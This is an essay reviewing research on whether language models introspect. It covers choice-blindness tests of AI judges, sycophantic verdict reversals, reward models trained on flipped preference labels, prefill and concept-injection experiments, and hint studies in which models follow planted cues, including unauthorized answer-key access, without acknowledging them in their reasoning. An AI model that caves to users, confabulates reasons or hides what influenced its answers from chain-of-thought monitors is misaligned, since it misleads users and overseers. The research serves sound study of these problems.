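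Catching the false statement may not show self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. The paper contrasts this with a person whose temperature is taken during sleep, and who wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. Anyone else in the room could have made the same report. By this standard, a model that rereads its own reply and says "No, I preferred A" has not introspected, since any other reader of the transcript could say the same. Nisbett and Wilson set a similar test for people when they compared participants' explanations with outsiders' guesses.

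Song and colleagues applied their test to temperature, the randomness setting. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered high, and when asked for a factual one they nearly always answered low, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same text.

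That experiment shows a lack of self-access more cleanly than Wu's deletion does. When a model rereads its earlier reasoning, it can use both the words and the activations it computes for them, and deleting the words removes both. Performance could therefore fall even in a model with some ability to monitor itself, because the model would lose much of what it had to monitor. A better test would give the full transcript to a different model and ask it which answer the first one had preferred. If the second model caught the false statement just as often, looking up the answer in the transcript would be enough to explain the result.

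Shallow matching does not fully explain the deletion result either. In this condition, which Wu calls choice-only, the transcript still shows the letter the model chose, so it contradicts the user, who names the other letter. DeepSeek-R1 still accepted the user's false statement about half the time. It may not have compared the letters, or it may have compared them but been more likely to accept the statement without an argument to repeat. Wu reports significant increases for only four of the fifteen models, so neither explanation should be generalized to all language models.

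A visible verdict affects what a model says next. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model and asked for a final answer. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible, and 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". When they told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model, the rates were similar, at 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

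Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a drive for self-consistency, because Gemma sticks only to its own answers. But the prompt identified whose answer it was, so the experiment shows that a model treats text differently when the text is labeled as its own. It doesn't show that the model could tell without the label. Researchers can test that by inserting an answer the model never gave into its turn.

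*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, concludes that models can have privileged access to their own states on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably. The survey is more open to self-access than Wu is, but Wu's results are compatible with its conclusion. They show that judges don't need such access to pass the test, and that some judges do badly when they no longer have the text.

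### Giving way to the user

In another condition, Wu's user described the model's choice correctly but disagreed with it, said that the other answer was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. The median acceptance rate across models was 91.4%. (A coding error gave the first two models a version that also misstated their choice. The other thirteen ran correctly.)

In this condition the user has the facts right, so there is no misreport to detect. Wu therefore distinguishes blindness, in which a model fails to detect that its choice has been misreported, from sycophancy, in which it can identify its choice but abandons it to agree with the user. A judge can show almost no blindness and still be sycophantic. The similarity between 91% of people missing a swap and 91.4% of models giving way is a coincidence, since the two figures measure different things.

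The distinction is sound, but Wu's calm condition does not separate blindness from sycophancy. "Great, so you preferred" is a friendly remark with a false premise, and models often accept the premises of friendly remarks. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls this premise endorsement, a subtle form of sycophancy in which a model builds on a user's flawed assumption instead of correcting it. Tone alone can have a large effect. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model endorsed opinions on contested topics 93% of the time when the prompt cast the exchange as a casual chat with a friend, but 5% of the time under a neutral prompt. Wu's six more accepting models may have failed to detect the error, or they may have detected it and gone along with it. Repeating the statement in a flat or even hostile tone would help distinguish these explanations.

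A third possibility is uncertainty, since a judge with no firm preference between two answers has little reason to defend its pick. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty by asking models the same multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times. They counted a model as certain only if it gave the same answer every time, and then suggested a new option to see whether it would switch. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 13.9% of the time when certain and 29.9% when uncertain. On medical diagnosis, the rates were nearly equal, at 16.6% and 18.1%. Llama 3.3 70B, which Wu also tested, switched on economics questions 7.0% of the time when certain and 77.2% when uncertain.

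Wu's measure of preference strength is much cruder. It labels a model's preference strong if the model picked the same answer as the original human annotator, and weak otherwise. This measures agreement rather than strength, since a model can strongly prefer the answer the annotator rejected or only slightly prefer the one the annotator chose. Asking each model for its pick many times, as Guo and colleagues did, would have separated firm choices from nearly random ones.

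Newer judges also change their verdicts when challenged, though less often after a single challenge. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or whether a person had written it. A single scripted challenge changed 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts, 26% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's and 32% of GPT-5's. Ten turns against another model that adapted its arguments changed between 62% and 91% of verdicts, depending on the task. The researchers chose borderline items, which raises the rates for the simpler challenges. The differences from Wu's 91.4% don't necessarily mean that models have improved, because the tasks and challenges also differ.

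An experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complicates the description of this behaviour as obedience. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had each model judge 100 pairs of answers. Neutral requests to reconsider changed none of the 200 verdicts. Challenges that favoured the other answer changed 49%, and those that appealed to outside experts changed 74%.

In that test, as in Wu's, the user always argued for the answer the judge had rejected, so the results couldn't distinguish judges that followed the user's opinion from judges that changed their verdicts whenever they were challenged. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second test in which the challenge named one of the answers regardless of what the judge had picked. Judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, but not towards the named answer, which their final verdicts matched 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3%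 after a neutral request. Wu's 91.4% shows that disagreement from a user can overturn a verdict, but without a similar control it can't show that the models were following the user's opinion.

When the judges reversed a verdict, their new justification usually had little in common with the old one, with an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign of after-the-fact rationalization. It may be, but an honest change of mind would also produce low overlap, because reasons for preferring B should differ from reasons for preferring A. A judge that could identify the mistake in its first assessment would provide stronger evidence of an honest change of mind.

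Most of the reversals (64%) moved away from human preferences. When challenged, the judges were slightly more likely to reverse a verdict that disagreed with human preferences (54%) than one that agreed (45%), so they were not flipping at random. But about 68% of the original verdicts agreed with human preferences, so more of the reversals came from that group. *Jagged Judges* reports that a similar share of changes under scripted challenges, 56% to 63%, moved away from the right answer.

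In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how three small models come to agree with a user's wrong answer. They chose factual questions that each model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, information about the user's opinion reached the last position of the prompt at around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. The opinion therefore changed which answer the model retrieved, rather than overriding one it had already retrieved. They then switched off a small set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carried the opinion. This removed most of the sycophantic answers and barely reduced the model's accuracy when the user stated no opinion.

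On this evidence, the opinion affects the model before it settles on the right answer, and the components that normally retrieve that answer retrieve the wrong one. A bare "Are you sure?" instead engages other heads, which suppress the original answer. These are small models answering trivia and science questions, so the finding may not carry over to a large judge that writes out an argument first. But it does suggest that some compliance by models may not come from noticing a problem and politely going along with it, even if that explains how people behave in a psychology laboratory.

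### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu also examined what happens when false preferences get into the training data. Wu took a public set of 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic, reversed the labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models on the result.

A reward model of the standard kind gives each answer a score r, and treats the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

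P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If 90% of people prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. If 20% of the labels are then reversed at random, A appears as the winner in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, and the best-fitting gap falls to about 1.05. With 30% reversed, the gap is 0.66. But A keeps the higher score until 50% of the labels are reversed, where the gap is zero.

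Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it scores the preferred answer higher. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two scores, so it can miss most of the damage from reversed labels. In Wu's experiments, reversing 16.3% of the training labels halved the average gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 32.6% halved it for one with 2 billion. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

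Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is fair with 10% of the labels reversed but understates the loss at 30%, where accuracy fell by 4.5 points. With half the labels reversed, the data contain no information about which answer people preferred, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points. The loss at 30% was therefore about a quarter of the loss with no preference information at all.

A final test used the reward models to choose the best of several answers. A reward model trained on clean labels picked answers that a separate scoring model rated 0.335 higher than random picks. The one trained on half-reversed labels did no better than chance, even though its own scores for the chosen answers kept rising as it had more to choose from. This is a good reason to be wary of a reward model's own scores. It is weaker evidence that accuracy checks miss the damage from reversed labels, because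 with half the labels reversed, an accuracy check would have caught the problem too.

The annotator experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the person had picked, and the original pick still recorded their choice. Ordinary annotation doesn't involve a swap and often doesn't ask for reasons. The reward-model experiments show how much damage false labels would do, but they don't measure how many false labels real training data contains. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in the Anthropic set are false, based on researchers and annotators agreeing on only about 63% of pairs.

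## Whether a model recognises words it did not choose

Kumaran and colleagues' experiment left open whether a model can recognize its own words without a label. Researchers can test this with a prefill, which is text that a user writes as the start of a model's reply. Some developers allow prefills, and the model then continues the reply as if it had written the prefill itself.

A prefill resembles the card trick more closely than Wu's experiment. In Wu's experiment, the user misdescribed an accurate transcript, so a judge could reread it and correct the user. A prefill puts the false answer into the transcript, much as the experimenter put the wrong photograph into the participant's hand. To disown that answer, a model has to rely on something other than the record of what it said.

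### The forced word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He forced a random word, such as "bread", as the reply. In the next turn he asked whether they had meant to say it, and they usually said it was an accident.

On its own, that denial is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A random word rarely fits the sentence, so anyone who read the exchange could guess that something had gone wrong. Lindsey describes two ways a model could reach the same conclusion. It could recompute what it would have said from the sentence, or it could consult the activations it had computed before the forced word appeared, which may include a prediction of its own reply.

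To find out whether those earlier activations matter, he altered them with a technique known as concept injection. The activations at one position and layer form a long list of numbers, or vector. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted the average for other words, which removes whatever all such requests have in common. Injection means adding a multiple of the result to the model's activations while it reads something else:

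h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activations, v is the concept vector and α sets the strength. The words in the prompt stay the same.

Lindsey injected the concept of the forced word while Claude Opus 4.1 read the original sentence. Across 50 pairings of sentences and words, the model then disowned the word less often. It also made up reasons for having said it. In one example it confidently gave a plausible reason. In the "bread" example the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it.

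The effect depended on which concept Lindsey injected and when. An unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the injection was not just making the model confused or agreeable. The matching concept also failed when he injected it after the forced word, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant that word. If having bread in its activations were enough to make the model say it had meant the word, the later injection should have worked too.

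Lindsey changed both the model's answer and the evidence of what came before it, whereas the experimenter in the card trick changed the photograph but left the participant's memory alone. The condition without an injection is therefore closer to the card trick, and in that condition the models usually rejected the word. With the injection, claiming the word is a reasonable mistake, because the evidence the model has about its earlier choice has been altered.

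Lindsey supplied the word, so the model was confabulating when it explained why it had chosen it. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found similar confabulation in models with an injected false belief about what the user had asked for. Some explained away the real request as the user's mistake.

It is less clear that Lindsey's injection faked an intention. He added the concept at the positions of the sentence, rather than where the model picks its reply, so the sentence itself may have seemed related to bread. "Bread" would then be a natural reply for a model that recomputed its answer from that sentence without using any plan. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model can copy words whose meaning has shifted. He accepts that recomputing an answer and using a plan are ends of a spectrum,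 because a model can draw on anything between the raw words and a finished plan. The experiment shows that the model's answer depends on activations from before the forced word, whether or not those activations amounted to a plan.

### Swapping what the model stored about the prompt

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, shifted the verdict in both directions. They used Llama-3.1-70B, whose activations they could edit freely, and overwrote vectors it had stored for later use. As the model processes each token, every layer saves two vectors, a key and a value. When the model writes later tokens, it uses the saved keys to find the relevant earlier positions and retrieves the values from those positions. Overwriting the saved vectors changes what the model can retrieve about the earlier text without changing the text itself.

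The researchers wrote eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a topic, such as haggis. They told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply. Llama had to answer the prompt, analyse its answer and finish with a verdict on whether the start was a prefill.

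In one test, Llama chose its own food and correctly reported that nobody had tampered with the reply. G. and Lindsey then replaced what it had stored about the open prompt with what it stored when reading the haggis prompt, and Llama reported a prefill that didn't exist. They produced this false alarm in all eight topics, but only by trying the swap at several different points. Swapping from the first token of the reply worked in five.

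In the opposite test, the researchers answered the open prompt with a prefill about haggis, which Llama flagged, and then made the same swap. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99, depending on the topic, and fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The researchers used only the five topics in which short prefills had reliably triggered detection, so these results are weak evidence of how often Llama detects prefills in general.

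The swap worked even when made after Llama had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. Llama therefore can't have reached its verdict while writing and reported it later. It made the comparison when it had to give a verdict, using what it had stored about the prompt.

G. and Lindsey interpret the stored vectors as containing Llama's intended topic. A simpler possibility is that swapping the vectors changed the question. After the first swap, Llama has in effect read a request to describe haggis, followed by a reply about some other food, which doesn't fit the request. After the second, the request is the same but the reply begins "Haggis is", which does fit. A model that checked only whether the answer suited the question would flip its verdict both times.

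To rule this out, researchers would need two prompts that make the same request but lead the model to plan different topics. They could also check, as with Wu's judges, whether another model gives the same verdicts after reading the same text.

Either way, the experiment is informative about the reasons a model cites. In a sample transcript on a similar prompt, Llama correctly flagged a prefilled reply about a colour, saying that the first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The instructions had suggested looking for changes of style and voice, which gave Llama a ready-made reason. But the swaps reversed verdicts without changing the reply's wording or tone. Nobody performed the swap on that particular transcript, but the reason Llama cited seems to have been at best part of the cause of its correct verdict.

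### Uncertainty as a sign of recognition

Models also react to foreign text in ways that don't show up in a verdict. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is its uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If a model gives one token a 99% chance and another 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. At 73% and 27% it is about 0.58.

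Five models each read replies to the same 20 questions, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. The gap was absent in models with around 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with around 70 billion.

G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but the name may overstate the effect, since a model could respond the same way to any predictable text, whoever wrote it. A model's own replies consist mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability, so they contain few surprises, and fewer surprises lead to lower entropy. The researchers confirmed part of this explanation by shifting Llama's activations in the direction associated with a surprising token, which raised its entropy.

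An opening that departed from the model's likely topic also raised entropy. Llama was more uncertain when continuing "Haggis is" after the open prompt than after the haggis prompt, and the other seven topics showed the same pattern. A plausible hypothesis is that Llama detects this uncertainty and bases its verdict on it.

G. and Lindsey split the effect of their swap into two components, one along the directions that track entropy and surprise and one containing everything else. Adding only the entropy and surprise component left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest reproduced the full effect. The spoken verdict and the automatic change in uncertainty therefore apparently use different mechanisms, at least in this model and to the extent that the researchers had identified the relevant directions.

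*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) found the same separation in behaviour in a much larger experiment. Cetoli had 19 models answer simple factual questions and, as the models wrote, replaced every "the" with an odd word, such as "canoe". In all 19, the tokens after a replacement became less predictable for the model on average, but fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned a substitution.

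Some models remarked that a word was out of place, in 1% to 46% of replies, but they weren't the ones with the biggest jumps in surprise. The jump was three times as large in gpt-oss-20B as in Qwen2.5-14B, which commented more than three times as often. When models explained the odd word, they tended to blame a typo, the user or themselves. Asked how many days there are in a week, one wrote, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!"

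That apology is a confabulation, since the model never chose the word. The rise in surprise shows that the replacement disrupted the model's predictions, because stray words make any text harder to continue. Like a widened pupil, it doesn't show that anything in the model identified the cause. Cetoli's models also had no warning, whereas Llama had been told that half its replies might start with someone else's words.

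### Inserted preferences

Inserted words that don't fit the context are easy to spot. A better parallel to choice blindness would insert a sensible answer that the model does not favour. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with 1,527 trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it only if the model made the same choice every time, which is a much stricter test of a stable preference than Wu's. For Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652 questions.

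The researchers inserted text in one of three places. They either started the model's reasoning and cut it off mid-sentence, wrote the first 25 or so words of its answer, or put a complete answer in an earlier turn, after which the user asked for a final choice.

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance separately. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and allowed only a one-line answer. They counted the model as resisting if its final position differed from the inserted one, whether or not it mentioned an insertion.

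When the inserted text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the place. It never raised a false alarm about untampered text. With inserted reasoning, it resisted 48.6% of the time and detected the insertion 35% of the time. In many trials it did one without the other:

| Where the researchers inserted text | Detected it but went along with it | Resisted without reporting it |
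|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

The two measures are somewhat related. The figures for inserted reasoning imply that Opus resisted in about 69% of the trials in which it detected the insertion, and in 38% of the others. But this doesn't show that noticing the insertion helped it resist. The detection question came last, so a model that had resisted could see that its reasoning supported one option and its answer was the other. In one such case, Opus cited the contradiction between its reasoning, which supported saltwater, and its answer, freshwater, as evidence of tampering. Resisting may therefore have helped Opus detect some of the insertions.

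The saltwater case also reverses Wu's recall cases. Wu falsified people's verdicts, and their reasons often still reflected the original choice. In the saltwater case, the researchers planted the reasons, and the verdict reflected the model's usual preference. The contradiction looks the same in both, and whether to trust the verdict or the reasons depends on which one someone altered.

Other evidence suggests that resistance and detection depend on different things. Wang and colleagues varied whether the inserted text supported or opposed the model's preference. They also had other models reword the target model's own text without changing the argument. For Opus 4.5, opposing its preference multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32 but the odds of detection by only 1.7. Rewording the text in another model's style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 and had little effect on resistance.

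The figure of 32 is less remarkable than it sounds. When the inserted text argues for what the model already prefers, the model can resist it only by abandoning that preference, which it will seldom do if the preference is stable. The contrast with style is still useful. A model can resist an insertion just because its preference hasn't changed. In one trial, the inserted answer was upbeat pop for background music, but Opus wrote "Lo-fi beats" when asked for its final answer. It may have noticed that the earlier answer wasn't its own, or it may just have answered the question again.

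If a model resists an insertion without reporting it, that shouldn't count as secret detection. People who play along with a swap can sometimes say so later, but when Wang and colleagues later asked Opus about insertions it had resisted without reporting, it said the text was its own. Four of the eight models they tested hardly ever detected an insertion but still resisted some.

### How much the question matters

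Detection rates also depend heavily on how researchers ask. Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of insertions a model catches and the share of untampered text it correctly accepts. Guessing scores 50%. In one comparison, for opposing text inserted into its reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 72% with the standard question, 86% when the question described how insertions work and what signs to look for, and 96% when it could reason before answering. Removing the phrase "prefill attack" lowered the model's accuracy in every condition.

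Warning Opus before it replied raised detection by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45 points. But in the earlier-turn condition, the warning also raised the false-positive rate for resistance from 1% to 12%, so Opus more often changed course when there was nothing to resist.

The 96% is less impressive given the clues Opus cited. When it detected inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned an odd structure, chiefly a visible tag marking the start of the reasoning. Opus rarely writes such a tag in reply to a casual question, so anyone who knew how it normally formats its answers could have spotted that the tag was out of place. The researchers couldn't insert text into the model's real reasoning, so they had to imitate that reasoning, tag included, in the visible reply.

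When text was inserted at the start of the answer, 77% of the explanations cited a mismatch of voice and 57% cited out-of-character content, such as a claim to have tasted gummy sweets. These are stated reasons, so they need checking like any others. The rewording experiment partly supports the voice explanation, because changing the style changed how often Opus detected the insertion. Wang and colleagues report no similar test that removed the tag.

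Style, formatting and contradictions are all in the transcript, so using these clues doesn't require access to an earlier intention. Opus may have an advantage in judging its own style, but that would come from knowing how it usually writes, not from remembering what it intended to write here.

### Noticing an injection without knowing what it is

Lindsey examined how much a model can learn from any internal evidence it uses for detection by telling Claude that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asking whether it detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Sometimes an injected concept affected the model's words but not its verdict. For example, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

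Lindsey counted a success only if the model both noticed the injection and named the concept, which makes the two seem like a single ability. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately, running the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies at the best layer for detection, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. For Llama, the corresponding peaks were 31.7% and 12.9%.

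When Qwen named a specific but incorrect concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been close to it, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

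Three further results support them. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, whereas right ones could take as many as 43, perhaps because the injected concept took time to affect the text. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed, but with injections at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. And when they replaced the model's earlier "Ok.", its reply to the instructions, with the injected word, naming improved more than detection did. When nothing was injected, the prefilled word alone never led either model to report an injection.

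Some of the detections are probably spurious. At one of the better settings, Qwen also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about an injection in itself, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

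Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more basic objection to Lindsey's trials. An injection was the only thing that made the model's state unusual, so a model that detected oddity in general would do just as well as one that detected injections. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without altering its activations directly. Four open models often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two. A correct report of an injection can therefore come from detecting oddity in general, though this doesn't prove that Claude, which they couldn't test, would make the same mistake.

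### What "checking an intention" can mean

Lindsey's forced-word result seems to conflict with the apples finding. If models can't tell which concept someone has injected, it shouldn't matter whether that concept matches the forced word, but it did. One possible explanation is that the experiments used different models and probably tested different mechanisms. In Opus 4.1, the forced-word effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer, while the ability to report injected thoughts peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

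Another answer is that comparing two things is easier than naming either of them. Lindsey suggests that attention might compare a representation of the word in the reply with a representation of what the model had been likely to say. The model could then detect whether the two match, but be unable to describe the intended word if they don't.

On the present evidence, "checking an intention" need only mean that a model compares the text in its turn with activations it stored earlier, and that the result affects whether it claims the text. Editing those activations changes the answer, so the check uses internal evidence, but this doesn't show that the model represents the activations as its intention. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. The rule would be reliable, and its report would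 depend on the internal state it describes, but it would involve nothing like reflection.

Even a reliable report of this sort may draw on information that is very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple linear classifier to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance, 11.1%. By the end of training, the model reached 89.6%. Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. The disturbance therefore leaves a trace even in a model with no self-knowledge, and reading that trace requires little self-knowledge. A model that learns to report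 the disturbance may have learned nothing about the rest of its computation. Rubin and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the model uses the same trace as their classifier.

An intention check also covers less than a reader usually wants to know. It can indicate whether a model was likely to say "bread", assuming it had settled on anything, but not why. Lindsey's models readily gave a reason once the forged evidence suggested that they had meant the word, and the check did not test that reason.

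Comparing Qwen 3's proverb answers with the model's earlier activations could help show whether the wrong letter was a slip. If those activations pointed to E until the last moment, the error would more likely be in the letter than in the reasoning. Asking Qwen 3 whether it meant the letter would be a much poorer test, because models often claim as their own words that someone else wrote. If the activations showed that the model was about to give that letter, researchers would still have to find out whether the written reasoning helped produce it.

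## When reasons are written before the verdict

To test whether a chain of thought reveals what caused the verdict, researchers usually plant a cause in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They added misleading cues to their prompts, such as worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, a blog post by a critic of this literature, accepts that the result rules out the simplest picture, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

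In April 2025, Anthropic published a similar test of two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science problems. The researchers used six kinds of hint. The four more innocent ones were a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had already given a certain answer, a visual pattern, and a block of metadata containing the answer. The other two were grading code that gave the answer away and a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system and could decide whether to use what it found.

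The researchers compared each model's answers with and without the hint. When a model switched to the hinted option, they inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether its chain of thought mentioned that influence. Claude's did 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the influence were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omissions.

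A switch is good evidence of influence, but not proof. Models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, and some of Anthropic's hints were correct, so a model may occasionally have solved the problem itself on its second try and had no influence to admit. Wrong hints mostly avoid this difficulty.

What an omission means is also debatable. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write arguments for C, and those arguments lead it to answer C. The written steps helped cause the verdict, although the model left out what prompted them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Under Barez and colleagues' conditions, such reasoning would be causally relevant but incomplete. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model used its own steps, but it doesn't explain why the model answered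 C rather than A, since it would have answered A without the professor's opinion.

### Hint tests on newer models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on twelve reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions from the same two exams. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relationship to model size.

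R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the figure Anthropic had reported. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and the new judge used a broader definition of an admission. The score depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

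| What the hint told the model | Admitted, according to Sonnet 4 | Admitted, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
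| Someone found this option in the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods disagree most in the cases involving the professor. A model might write that the professor favours C and then argue for C on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as an admission, but Sonnet may not. An admission rate therefore means little without knowing how "admission" was defined, and the gap between 39% and 74.8% is poor evidence that R1 has become more candid.

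According to Sonnet, models were least likely to admit the influence of an answer they had supposedly given before. This hint is the one most like choice blindness, because it gives the model a false account of what it chose. When the hint changed the model's answer, the model usually argued for the new answer as though it had reached that answer from the question alone. But the model still had to choose an answer, whereas Johansson's participants were explaining a choice they thought they had already made.

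Someone who reads only the final reply learns much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of them, only in its reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young found a similar gap and describes it as systematic suppression. That description goes further than the evidence supports, because a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning, embarrassing or not.

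Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They used 60 GPQA questions that the model could answer correctly at least half the time, so it had less reason to follow a wrong hint out of ignorance. They measured how often the model gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted how often it gave that answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which could easily be chance, and 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI shows only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, and the summary may omit some acknowledgments of the hint.

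GPT-5.5 was also the most likely to conceal a hint it had followed, although Gemini 3 Flash followed hints more often. The problem clearly persists in newer models, and the differences between models are now much larger than any trend over time.

### The same question in reverse

Most prompts don't contain a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions. If a model answers yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", at least one answer is wrong, and the reasoning behind the two can't follow a single consistent rule.

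They wrote 4,834 such pairs, on topics such as the locations of places and the release dates of films, and collected ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points, and it did worse on the version whose correct answer went against that lean.

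In one flagged pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to both questions. The first was whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. The model's reasoning was that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern hemisphere, and it correctly concluded no. The same reasoning gives yes to the reversed question, whether the salt flat is south of the river. But for that question, the model's reasoning was that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and it answered no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second, so its accuracy fell from 99% to 37%.

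Either argument would look acceptable on its own. Each supports the verdict it comes with, as the shoppers' praise of the stockings did. You have to see both arguments to notice that the standard has changed.

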